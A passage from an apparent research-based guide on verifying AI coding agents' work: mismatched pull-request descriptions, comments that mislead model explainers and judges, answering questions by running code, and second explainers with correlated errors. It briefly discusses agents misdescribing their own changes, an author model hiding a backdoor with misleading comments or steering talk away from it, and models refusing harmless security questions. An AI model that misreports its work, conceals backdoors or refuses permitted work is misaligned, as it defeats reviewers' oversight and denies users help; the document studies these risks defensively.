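Nineteen of the roughly 570 unflagged pull requests in the sample had misaligned descriptions, or about 3%. At that rate, about 760 of all 22,841 unflagged pull requests would have misaligned descriptions, nearly twice as many as the score flagged. This estimate is probably too high, because the sample contained more low-scoring pull requests than a random one would. But it suggests that 1.7% understates the problem, even for the kinds of mismatch that the score can detect.

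A more serious limit is that none of the three signals measures whether the description is accurate about what the code does. If a description reads "rounds each payment to the nearest cent" but the new code always rounds down, the description could still get a perfect score, because it may have a suitable length, mention the right files and fit its label. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss subtle mismatches. A developer therefore can't use 1.7% as the probability that an agent's description is false.

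### What the acceptance rates show

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged pull requests that they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. Reviewers may notice bad descriptions and reject them, but these differences alone don't establish that.

Much of the gap comes from Copilot, which supplied 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. Only 3.4% of those were accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates work out to about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest. Some of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have been unfinished. The paper's advice to reviewers includes checking that the diff isn't empty and looking for markers of unfinished work, such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent announces a change and never makes it, the description is wrong and the maintainer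 has nothing to accept, so the rejection is little evidence of whether reviewers can spot a false description of working code.

The association remained when Gong and colleagues accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the study is observational and can't establish that the descriptions caused the rejections. For Cursor, however, maintainers accepted flagged pull requests almost as often as the others (67.7% against 73.3%), and more than half of the hand-classified mismatches understated the scope. Cursor had only 31 flagged pull requests, too few to settle the matter, but the result is what one would expect if reviewers tend to miss omissions.

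The paper also advises reviewers to be suspicious of a description that seems too short for the amount of code. This check takes seconds and is worth doing, but it will not catch an error such as a payment rounded the wrong way.

### Agents compared with people

People write poor descriptions too. Two 2026 studies compare agents' descriptions with human ones, using the same collection of pull requests as Gong and colleagues. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

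*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. It measured how similar each description was to its diff, using shared vocabulary and two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have related meanings. The agents' descriptions scored slightly higher on every measure, averaging 0.94 against 0.93 with one model and 0.83 against 0.78 with the other. Agents also tended to make smaller and more localised changes, which are presumably easier to describe.

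As with summaries, however, similarity is a poor measure of accuracy. The comparison also covers only merged pull requests, and maintainers rejected 291 of the 406 pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, assessed pull request descriptions and commit messages separately. A commit is one saved step of the work, and a pull request may contain several. Agents did slightly better than people on commit messages, with a median similarity to the code change of 0.72 against 0.68, but slightly worse on pull request descriptions, at 0.86 against 0.88. Agents seem to describe single steps well but have a little more trouble combining them into one account.

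Pham and Ghaleb score the description of a whole pull request by comparing it with the commit messages, not the code, so a description that repeats an agent's false commit message scores well. They score the agent's commit messages by comparing them with messages another model wrote from the diff, so that model's errors affect the result. They warn that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

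Agents' descriptions appear to be about as relevant to the code as people's, but these studies don't establish how many are true. Pham and Ghaleb cite earlier research that found hallucinated content in about 20% of generated commit messages. That figure is much higher than 1.7% and more useful to a reader than a similarity score, though it comes from different models and data.

### Misleading text and models that read code

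A false comment can do further damage when someone asks a model to explain the code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the code or the text around it. The researchers gave 17 models 1,279 questions about short programs. In the main task, the model had to predict a function's output for a given input. The researchers then altered the programs without changing the correct answers, and asked again.

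Lam and colleagues added misleading text in three ways. They had GPT-4o write statements that plainly contradicted the code, and inserted some as comments beside parts of the program such as function definitions and return statements. They inserted others as print commands, which display text without changing the function's return value. They also added comments with a plausible but false hint about the output. In separate tests, they changed the code's appearance without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or inserting code that never runs.

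When the models answered directly, their accuracy in predicting outputs fell by an average of 23.2% in relative terms, so a model that had answered 70% of the questions correctly would drop to about 54%. When the models reasoned step by step first, the average fall was 13.8%. Both averages include the changes to the code's appearance, but misleading comments alone lowered accuracy by similar amounts, roughly 24% for direct answers and 15% with step-by-step reasoning.

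Models trained to reason at length resisted most of the alterations much better, but the plausible hints still caused trouble and made them write two to three times as much reasoning. In one case, QwQ-32B correctly worked out that a function would return -1, then came to a comment that gave the answer as 12. It tried to justify 12, could not square it with its own calculation, and kept repeating the same reasoning. The hints lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by between 11 and 28 percentage points, depending on its settings and the set of questions, but DeepSeek-R1's by at most about two points.

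These models are now old, and current ones probably do better, as GPT-5.2 did in the mutation test. The test with inserted comments is harsher than ordinary use because most comments that a competent model writes are true. But it may also be too mild, because the inserted comments often contradicted the code in obvious ways. An author that misunderstands its own program is likely to write a comment that fits the program's apparent purpose, much like the plausible hints. An author trained or instructed to hide a backdoor could choose the comment that best conceals it.

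The harm also depended on the task. When the models had to find an input that would produce a given output, the comments that plainly contradicted the code did not lower their accuracy on average. Many inputs can be correct, so a model can sometimes find one without working through the part of the code that the comment misdescribes. The plausible hints still lowered accuracy on this task, by an average of about 20% when the models answered directly and 12% when they reasoned step by step.

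### Judges influenced by comments and names

False text might lower a model's accuracy just by distracting it, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model treated the text as true. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) makes this point about misleading names and proposes checking whether the model's answers shift toward what the names suggest.

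When a model judges whether code is correct, its answers are easy to move in a chosen direction. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one faulty solution. They removed the existing comments and asked models whether each solution did what the problem required. Then they made superficial changes that did not affect correctness and asked again. The table shows, for two of the models, the share of Python solutions each accepted as correct.

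| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct code | GPT-4o: faulty code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |

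The comment "correct code" made GPT-4o accept nearly half of the faulty programs, up from 37%. Few authors would write exactly that, but a coding agent may well write "handles all edge cases", which could have a similar effect. Comments that misdescribed the task made the judges reject more programs, both correct and faulty. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell most for correct Java programs, by 26.7 percentage points. Comments affected LLaMA-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, even more. The comment "correct code" raised its acceptance of correct Python programs from 49.0% to 83.3%, and of faulty ones from 16.5% to 41.9%.

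The comments mostly changed how often GPT-4o accepted programs, whether correct or faulty. Without a comment, it accepted correct Python programs about 48 percentage points more often than faulty ones. With either "correct code" or the misdescribed task, the difference was still about 43 points. A favourable comment therefore gets more correct programs accepted, but also more faulty ones.

Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Misdescribing the task shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict helped somewhat. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this reduced the accuracy lost to the "correct code" comment on faulty Python programs from 11.7 points to 6.7. But the judge's average accuracy on programs without any added comment also fell, from 71.6% to 66.75%.

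Surprisingly, random names usually made the judges more accepting of a program. Even two-letter random names had this effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer who worries that an author's names are misleading therefore can't assume that replacing them with random letters will produce a neutral reading.

Comments do not always matter this much. *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (2026) found that they made little difference to how well models detected security vulnerabilities, although removing them made weaker models do worse. Someone who relies on a model for one kind of question should therefore test it on that kind.

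### Stripping comments or keeping them

A developer can strip the author's comments out of the code before asking for an explanation. Software that parses the code can remove ordinary comments from a copy without changing what the program does. Removing docstrings can change what it does, because some programs read their own docstrings when they run, but this doesn't matter if the copy is only for the explainer to read.

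The main reason to strip comments is to keep the explainer from repeating false ones. Stripping also makes agreement between the explanation and the comments more informative. If the explainer's input includes the comment "halves the dose for patients with kidney disease" and its explanation makes the same claim, the reader can't tell whether the claim was derived from the code. If the explanation makes that claim when the comment has been removed, the reader has some evidence that the comment is true.

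Comments that describe faulty code seem to be of little use to a model looking for the fault. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), researchers gave bug-fixing models comments generated from the buggy code. The models did no better with these comments than without them, and sometimes slightly worse, apparently because the comments presented the wrong behaviour as intended. An author that doesn't notice its own mistake may well write such comments.

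Telling the explainer to ignore the comments is a weaker remedy than removing them. CodeCrash tested such an instruction on one set of questions. GPT-4o's accuracy with misleading comments rose only from 45.7% to 45.9%, compared with 64.5% on the original code. The instruction helped more with step-by-step reasoning, raising DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from about 70% to 82%, but the model had scored 92% without the misleading comments.

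The case for keeping comments is that some contain information the code lacks. An explainer can report from the code alone that a program deletes records after 90 days, but it needs a comment to report that 90 days is a legal limit or that the author assumed all dates were in one time zone. True comments can also help a model with the code itself. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), giving models correct comments from elsewhere raised their success rate at writing programs by 17.2% on average. Comments that looked similar but described a wrong solution left the rate unchanged, and comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. The models were writing code, not explaining it, so this is only indirect evidence about explainers.

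In the same study, suppressing comments while a model wrote code lowered the success rate by up to 14.5% for models that depend on them, although it helped some others. It is therefore safer to let the author comment as usual and remove the comments from a copy afterwards than to forbid comments.

Stripping the comments also prevents the explainer from reporting where they contradict the code, which is a useful clue to a fault. A developer can avoid this by getting an explanation of the stripped copy first and then comparing it with the original comments. In the kidney example, the developer would ideally find that the dose is halved only for adults in the explanation but for all patients in the comment. That mismatch is reason enough to open the function, even before the developer knows which is right.

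This comparison fails when the author and the explainer make the same mistake, for instance when both describe the standard algorithm they expect instead of the code in front of them. Stripping the comments also leaves names and printed messages in place. The name get_min still suggests that a method returns the smallest item, even if it doesn't.

If there is time for only one explanation, whether to strip the comments first should depend on the question. For "What does this code do?", stripping them is usually the better default, especially with a capable explainer. For "Why is the limit 90 days?", the comments may hold the only answer, but a reader who still has the original request to the author should check it first, since a comment about the program's purpose is only the author's interpretation of that request. Whether to show the explainer the request is a separate decision that affects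 how independent its explanation is.

A developer can also test how much a particular model relies on comments by adding a false comment to each of a few functions whose behaviour is already known, then asking for an explanation with and without it. If the false comments change the model's explanation of what the code does, it is better to strip the comments before asking about the rest of the program.

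## Asking questions about a program: answers read off the code and answers obtained by running it

Asking a question lets the reader choose the subject, which in a summary or comment is up to the writer. Someone responsible for the medical program might ask, "What happens if the patient is under two?" A language model can answer in three ways, and each requires the reader to trust something different.

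### Three ways to answer one question

The model can read the code and reply, "The program gives no dose and refers the patient to a paediatrician." The reader has to trust that the model found all the code that depends on age and worked out correctly what it does. CodeCrash showed that models make mistakes at this even with short functions.

The model can give the same reply and cite lines 210 to 214. A reader who opens those lines and finds a rule that refers every patient under two no longer depends on the model's reading of them. But the reader still has to trust that no other line affects the answer. An emergency rule at line 90 might return a dose before the program reaches line 210, and the reader couldn't tell that from the citation.

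The model can also translate the question into a call to the program, such as `recommend(age=1, weight=10, diagnosis="ear infection")`, run it and report the result. The program applies the rules, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's understanding of them. If the emergency rule covers this patient, its dose will be in the result. The user still has to trust the model's translation and report. For example, if the program measures age in months, this call describes a one-month-old baby. The result also covers only one child with an ear infection, although the question was about every patient under two.

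A one-line call is much easier to check than a reading of 40,000 rules, and a reader who reruns it doesn't need to trust the model's report. Many programming languages also have tools that record which lines ran. With such a record, the list of relevant lines comes from the run, not the model, so for that one patient it will include the emergency rule.

### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest example of a system that answers questions by running code. TalkToModel answers questions about a trained prediction model, such as one that predicts diabetes from a table of patient data. Its language model only translates the question, and ordinary code produces the answer.

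1. Before any conversation, the system builds a small formal language for the data. It has operations such as filtering the patients, changing a value and making a prediction, and it accepts only the column names in that table.
2. From templates, the system generates 20,000 to 40,000 example questions with their translations, and trains a language model on them.
3. When a user types a question, the language model translates it into operations. The system blocks any output that would break the grammar, so every translation can run.
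4. Ordinary code carries out the operations on the data and the prediction model.
5. Ordinary code also inserts the results into a sentence that the researchers wrote in advance.

In one conversation, a user asks what a model predicts for patients older than 30 and how those predictions would change if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The system selects those patients, runs the prediction model, adds 10 to each BMI and runs the model again. It replies that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. Both figures come from running the prediction model, so the language model has no opportunity to invent them.

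TalkToModel could still have translated the question wrongly. If it had selected patients with a BMI over 30 instead of patients older than 30, its reply would have correctly answered a different question. It partly guards against this by restating the selection in every reply ("On data with age greater than 30.0"), so an attentive user can notice the mismatch.

Such errors were common with the language models of 2022. Slack and colleagues tested the translations on 536 questions about diabetes, credit and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The best model, a version of T5, matched the reference translation for 76.8% of the diabetes questions, 63.5% of the credit questions and 66.4% of the COMPAS questions. When a question needed a combination of operations absent from the training examples, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since current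 models are far better at writing short pieces of code.

People nevertheless did well with TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the field. Each participant answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard that offered similar analyses through menus and charts.

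| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the dashboard errors came from two questions that required several steps through its menus, so a large part of TalkToModel's advantage was in finding the right analysis. The researchers also supplied the questions, and TalkToModel could answer all of them. The study therefore shows that answers obtained by running code help people who already know what to ask.

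An answer obtained by running code can still be an estimate. A count of predictions is exact, but when a user asks how important BMI is, TalkToModel runs several standard methods for estimating importance and reports the result from the one that does best on a test of faithfulness. That estimate can be wrong even though the language model can't distort it.

TalkToModel does not use the internals of the prediction model, so it would work just as well for a neural network. A good answer obtained by running a generated program is therefore not evidence that the program has made anything easier to inspect.

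### When the model reads instead

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 read and describe a prediction model. They used generalized additive models, which predict by adding up one contribution from each feature. A graph shows each contribution, for example how the predicted risk of death from pneumonia changes with age. The researchers gave GPT-4 each graph as a list of numbers.

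GPT-4 read the value at a given point correctly in 64 of 75 cases and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. It also judged whether each graph was monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls. It recognised 11 of the 12 monotone graphs but also called 9 of the 50 others monotone, so 9 of the 20 graphs it called monotone were not.

Bordt and colleagues describe most of the nine errors as honest mistakes, because the graphs were almost monotone. Whether that excuses the errors depends on how the description will be used. In their pneumonia model, predicted risk falls when creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, rises above about 5, and again above about 10.4. High creatinine usually means worse health, so a description that left out those drops would omit what a doctor most needs to know.

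A few lines of code could have answered all three kinds of question without error, since each needs only a lookup or a comparison of neighbouring numbers. A model that can write that code should do so instead of estimating the answer. Even GPT-3.5, the weaker model in the study, might have been able to write the lookup, though it read only 3 of 75 values correctly.

One clear advantage of reading was that GPT-4 could point out odd results. When the researchers asked it to look for anything surprising in the creatinine graph, it noted the dips and suggested that very ill patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the response as accurate and potentially useful. Running the model would have given the numbers, but someone would still have had to notice that they were odd.

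The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 was describing the graphs or recalling what it already knew. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 then reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. Its description also changed when they inverted a model of iris flowers. These reversals are much larger than the one-line changes that GPT-4 often missed in the mutation test, so the two results don't conflict. Bordt and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive and would treat all such answers as "helpful suggestions rather than final answers".

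### Questions about whole repositories

Several benchmarks now measure how well models answer developers' questions about large programs. For *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 77,100 GitHub discussions to find out what developers ask, then prepared 720 questions about 15 Python projects totalling over 3.4 million lines of code. On average, an answer draws on nearly nine functions in three files. Experts revised the reference answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the models' answers against them, giving up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning.

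The best score in the tests was 70.79 out of 100, from GPT-5.1 working as an agent that could search the project. This total overstates how correct the answers were, since they averaged 12.3 out of 20 for correctness and 16.8 for relevance. Without access to the project, GPT-5.1 scored 61.41 overall but did better on clarity (16.9 against 15.6). Clarity is evidently a poor guide to whether the model has looked at the code.

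Models scored lowest on questions about a system's architecture (61.8 on average) and about where data or control passes through the program (65.1). Both kinds of question require the model to work out behaviour from several places in the code. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) describes an agent that plans its exploration of the code more systematically, which improved scores by 4–7% over other agents. Scores from *SWE-QA* (2026), a separate multiple-choice benchmark with the same name, are not comparable with these.

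GPT-5.1's score without the code suggests that it had already learned something about these well-known projects. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly by testing four models in three conditions: with no access to the project, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the code, comments and documentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, access to the code raised scores by an average of 0.23. Documentation added less than 0.01 on questions answerable from the code, and 0.071 on questions written to depend on documentation.

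The first of those results follows partly from the study's design, because the researchers had removed any claims that depended on documentation when preparing the reference answers. It still suggests that developers lose little by stripping the comments before asking what the code does. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) takes another approach to the problem of models answering from memory and uses little-known projects. These are closer to a newly generated program, which can't have been in any model's training data, so scores on famous projects probably overstate how well a model will answer questions about one.

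Code-QA-Bench also scored answers on specificity, which rewards naming particular files and functions. Once models had access to the code, all of them averaged at least 4.78 out of 5 on this measure, so good answers differed from bad ones in accuracy and completeness. Citations are useful to a reader who opens them, but their presence is almost no indication that an answer is good.

### Questions that require running the program

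The benchmarks above accept answers that a model reached only by reading the code. For *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), professional engineers wrote 124 questions that require running the software. One asks for the exact sequence of connection attempts a mail server makes when the destination never responds, and how long each takes. The engineers also wrote a checklist of facts for each answer. A language model checks the answer against this list, and the answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

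In the original tests, published in May 2026, the best model passed 40.8% of the questions. Newer models do considerably better. Claude Opus 5 leads the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, with 63.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 59.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Some models, including Claude Fable 5, also lost points because their security filters made them refuse harmless questions. A developer who asks about security may get similar refusals.

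An answer that fails here may still be mostly right, because missing one item on a checklist of about 12 is enough to fail. If a model satisfied each item independently 96% of the time, it would pass on 0.96^12, or about 61%, of the questions. Failures probably cluster on hard questions, in which case the actual rate per item is below 96%. Either way, more than a third of the best model's answers lacked at least one fact that the engineers considered essential.

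One question was why replies sent through SimpleLogin, an email forwarding service, sometimes reached the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and recorded where each went. After it deleted one contact, a reply went to a different user, which demonstrated the fault. But it never tried an address that matched no contact, so it failed the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in the code but tested only one reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code.

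GPT-5.4's answer was accurate about everything it ran but still incomplete, so an answer obtained by running a program can also omit information if the model leaves out relevant cases. Raghavendra and colleagues found that incomplete information was the main reason GPT models failed. Among Claude models, the main reason, at 46%, was that they explained the code when the question called for evidence from a run. A language model classified the failures, so the percentage is approximate.

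An agent that can run a program may not have done so. TalkToModel always executes the question and fills in a sentence template, whereas a coding agent decides whether to run anything, chooses the cases and writes the report. It helps to ask for the exact commands and their raw output, and to rerun at least one command. Repeating the question in a new session can also help, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Across all the tasks in SWE Atlas, which include writing tests and reorganising code, GPT-5.4 succeeded 43.5% of the time but succeeded on all three attempts for only 29.2% of tasks.

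### What running cannot settle

Suppose the medical program has a rule that no patient under two may receive a certain cough medicine. The developer can run the program for a child of 23 months and a child of 24 months, and see that the medicine appears only for the older one. This shows what the rule does in those two cases, but other questions about the rule are harder to answer.

Running a program cannot show why a rule is there. The developer can delete an age limit from a copy and see which recommendations change, which shows what the rule does now. But the program would behave identically whether its author took the limit from a medical guideline, copied it from a neighbouring rule or misunderstood the request. A model asked about the rule might answer that young children are at greater risk of side effects. This is plausible, but the program's behaviour could not refute it as the reason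 for the rule. Any evidence would be in the original request, the project's history or a guideline that the developer can look up.

In SWE-QA, models scored highest on "why" questions, averaging 69.8, and did best within that group on questions about the reasons for design decisions, at 71.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that these reasons are often given in comments and documentation. If so, the model is largely repeating what the developers wrote. Experts working with a language model produced the reference answers, so a high score may partly reflect agreement on what sounds reasonable. *CoReQA* (2025) and *RepoProbe* (2026) instead draw on answers from developers' discussions of their own projects, which are better evidence of intent.

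The other difficult question is "Is there any patient under two who gets the medicine?" A single run can show that the answer is yes, but showing that it is no would take a run for every possible patient. Suppose age in months has 24 possible values, weight has 131 (from 2 to 15 kg in steps of 100 g), and the program checks ten yes-or-no conditions. There are then 24 × 131 × 2^10, or about 3.2 million, possible patients, and a computer running 1,000 a second could finish in under an hour. With 30 conditions it would take more than a century, so the developer would need a proof or an analysis of the code instead.

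Reading the code and running it work well together on such questions. A model that reads the code might find that the emergency rule comes before the age rule and suggest a patient to whom both apply. Running the program on that patient then shows whether the guess is correct. A wrong guess does little harm, so the model doesn't need to be reliable to be useful. But if it finds no such patient, the developer can't conclude that none exists.

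### Knowing what to ask

All of these methods depend on someone asking the right question. Suppose the medical program treats a missing age as zero. An adult whose record lacks a date of birth then gets the recommendation for a newborn. Every answer about patients under two could be correct, and the developer might still never discover the error because they wouldn't think to ask about missing ages.

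A longer conversation might help if the model brings up such things itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They write about understanding language models, but much of their argument also applies to programs. Over many turns, the model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next. They compare the model to a teacher, whose success depends on what the student understands. A model with no idea of what the user knows has to guess what to explain or explain everything at length.

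Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that a conversation with a model may miss important behaviour. They therefore consider methods that examine a model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work, especially if the model might be deceptive. They also acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that researchers will find it hard to compare methods or reproduce results because each user's replies change the course of the conversation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also makes this last criticism.

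Explaining a program avoids some of these problems because the model doesn't need to understand itself, and the user can run the program whenever an answer seems doubtful. Kim and colleagues suggest that a deceptive model would struggle to stay consistent through a long conversation, particularly if researchers could compare its answers with evidence from its internals. A program gives the user that kind of evidence with little effort. But a model can hide a backdoor without contradicting itself by steering the conversation away from it.

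The user can reduce that risk by getting some questions from sources other than the model. A script can list every input the program reads, and the user can ask what happens when each one is missing, zero or unusually large. Such a list would have led the user to ask about missing ages.

Kim and colleagues also propose testing whether a conversation has worked by checking whether the person can now predict what the model will do in new cases. This test is easier with a program. After the conversation, the developer could write down the recommendation they expect for each of 20 patients and then run the program on those patients. Someone other than the explainer should choose the patients, and some should have incomplete records.

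## Using a second model as an independent explainer

Running a program shows what it does only in the cases someone tries. The reader still depends on an explainer to describe the whole program and suggest which cases to try. A common suggestion is to ask a second model for an explanation and compare the two. Suppose that in the summary from the model that wrote the medical program, every patient with kidney disease gets half the usual dose, but in the second model's summary, only adults with kidney disease do. The reader then knows which function to check. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first, though it doesn't have to be more accurate.

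An independent explainer differs from the model that wrote the program in its weights, the information it receives, or what its training rewarded. Each difference removes a different kind of error.

### Weights, information and reward

A second model with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can avoid errors peculiar to the first. If one model often misreads Python expressions that count backwards from the end of a list, a model from another company may read them correctly. But both models may have learned some of the same errors from the same training material. For example, both may describe the textbook merge sort when the code does something else.

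An explainer can make errors because of what it reads besides the code. Removing the comments from the code can prevent such errors. So can withholding the request, which makes the explainer less likely to describe the code as fulfilling it. The explainer can still misread the code. Without the request, it also can't check whether the program does what its users wanted, so a person or another model has to make that comparison.

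A second model trained with a different reward can avoid errors that the author model's training encouraged. If people rated the author's work more highly when its descriptions sounded confident, it may have learned to describe its programs too favourably. A model trained to find faults had no such incentive. This matters most if the author has planted a backdoor, because its own explanation would presumably leave the backdoor out. A different reward does much less to prevent honest mistakes in reading the code.

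A second explainer may differ from the model that wrote the program only in its weights or only in the information it receives. A new session with the same model, given the code without its comments, has different information but the same weights. If another company's model is given the first model's summary and asked "Is this right?", it has different weights but much of the same information, and may simply agree with the summary.

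### How much a second explainer can add

Let *p* now stand for the probability that one explainer misses a change in a program. Let *r* be the correlation between the misses of two equally accurate explainers. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same changes. Both explainers then miss a change with probability

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is what unrelated misses would give. The second follows from the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability *p*, *r* is the probability that both happen minus *p*², all divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

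GPT-5.2's summaries missed 14.7% of the changes in the mutation test. The table shows what a second explainer with the same miss rate would add.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss the change | Second explainer misses a change that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 57% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 100% |

If the two models' misses are unrelated, the second explainer removes about 85% of the remaining risk. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, it removes about 43%. At a correlation of 1 it removes none, although the reader may feel more confident because the two explanations agree.

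A less accurate second explainer can be the better choice if its misses are unrelated to the first explainer's. One that misses 30% of changes would bring the joint miss rate down to 4.4%. That is about half the rate with a second explainer that is as accurate as the first but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

These figures assume the reader notices the change whenever either explanation reveals it. That is realistic for two short explanations of one function, but much less so for two long summaries worded differently throughout.

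### Faults in separately written programs

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This method was expected to be very reliable because separate teams were assumed to make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

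Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 127, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

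The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same habits from the same lecturers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame either, which an earlier experiment had tested. They traced the shared faults they describe to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical computing. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a line is to measure the angle at one of them. More than one program checked only for an angle of zero, although the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

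Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also describe systems that compare two programs without taking a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. A reader can compare two explanations in the same way and check the code if they disagree. Neither comparison detects a mistake that both versions make.

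*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

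Most of the faults came from two similar conditions, which both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The points therefore fit inside a circle of radius 6, but the faulty programs report that they don't. An explainer that confuses the same two circles could report that this code correctly checks whether the points fit.

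Ron and colleagues also computed *r*, the correlation between two programs' failures, for pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Among the 158 such pairs from different agent systems, *r* was exactly 1 for 87 and zero or negative for 50. Among 52 such pairs from the same agent system, it was 1 for 34 and zero or negative for only 6. Changing the agent therefore helped somewhat, but in most cases two programs either shared a misunderstanding completely or did not share it at all, which an average value of *r* would hide. In the other 749 pairs from different agent systems, at least one program never failed, so the two could not fail together.

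Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the 387, and two sound programs can easily outvote one very bad one. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two of their members failed on the same inputs.

This experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five programming languages and three ways of prompting. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the benefit it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice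 of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt.

This suggests that a different model is more useful as a second explainer than another session with a reworded prompt. The evidence is indirect, because all these studies had people or models write programs, not explain them. An explainer can read the code, which should prevent some of the errors made when writing a program. But GPT-4 could read the code in the mutation test and still described textbook algorithms.

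### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with more options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

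These percentages are agreement rates, which describe how alike two models' answers are when both are wrong, whereas the correlation *r* describes how often the models are wrong on the same items. Both matter to a reader with two explanations. Different false statements about a function conflict, which may lead the reader to open the code, but identical ones look like confirmation.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the second leaderboard, the company mattered more than accuracy. A developer who pairs the best models from two companies may therefore get less independence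 than they expect.

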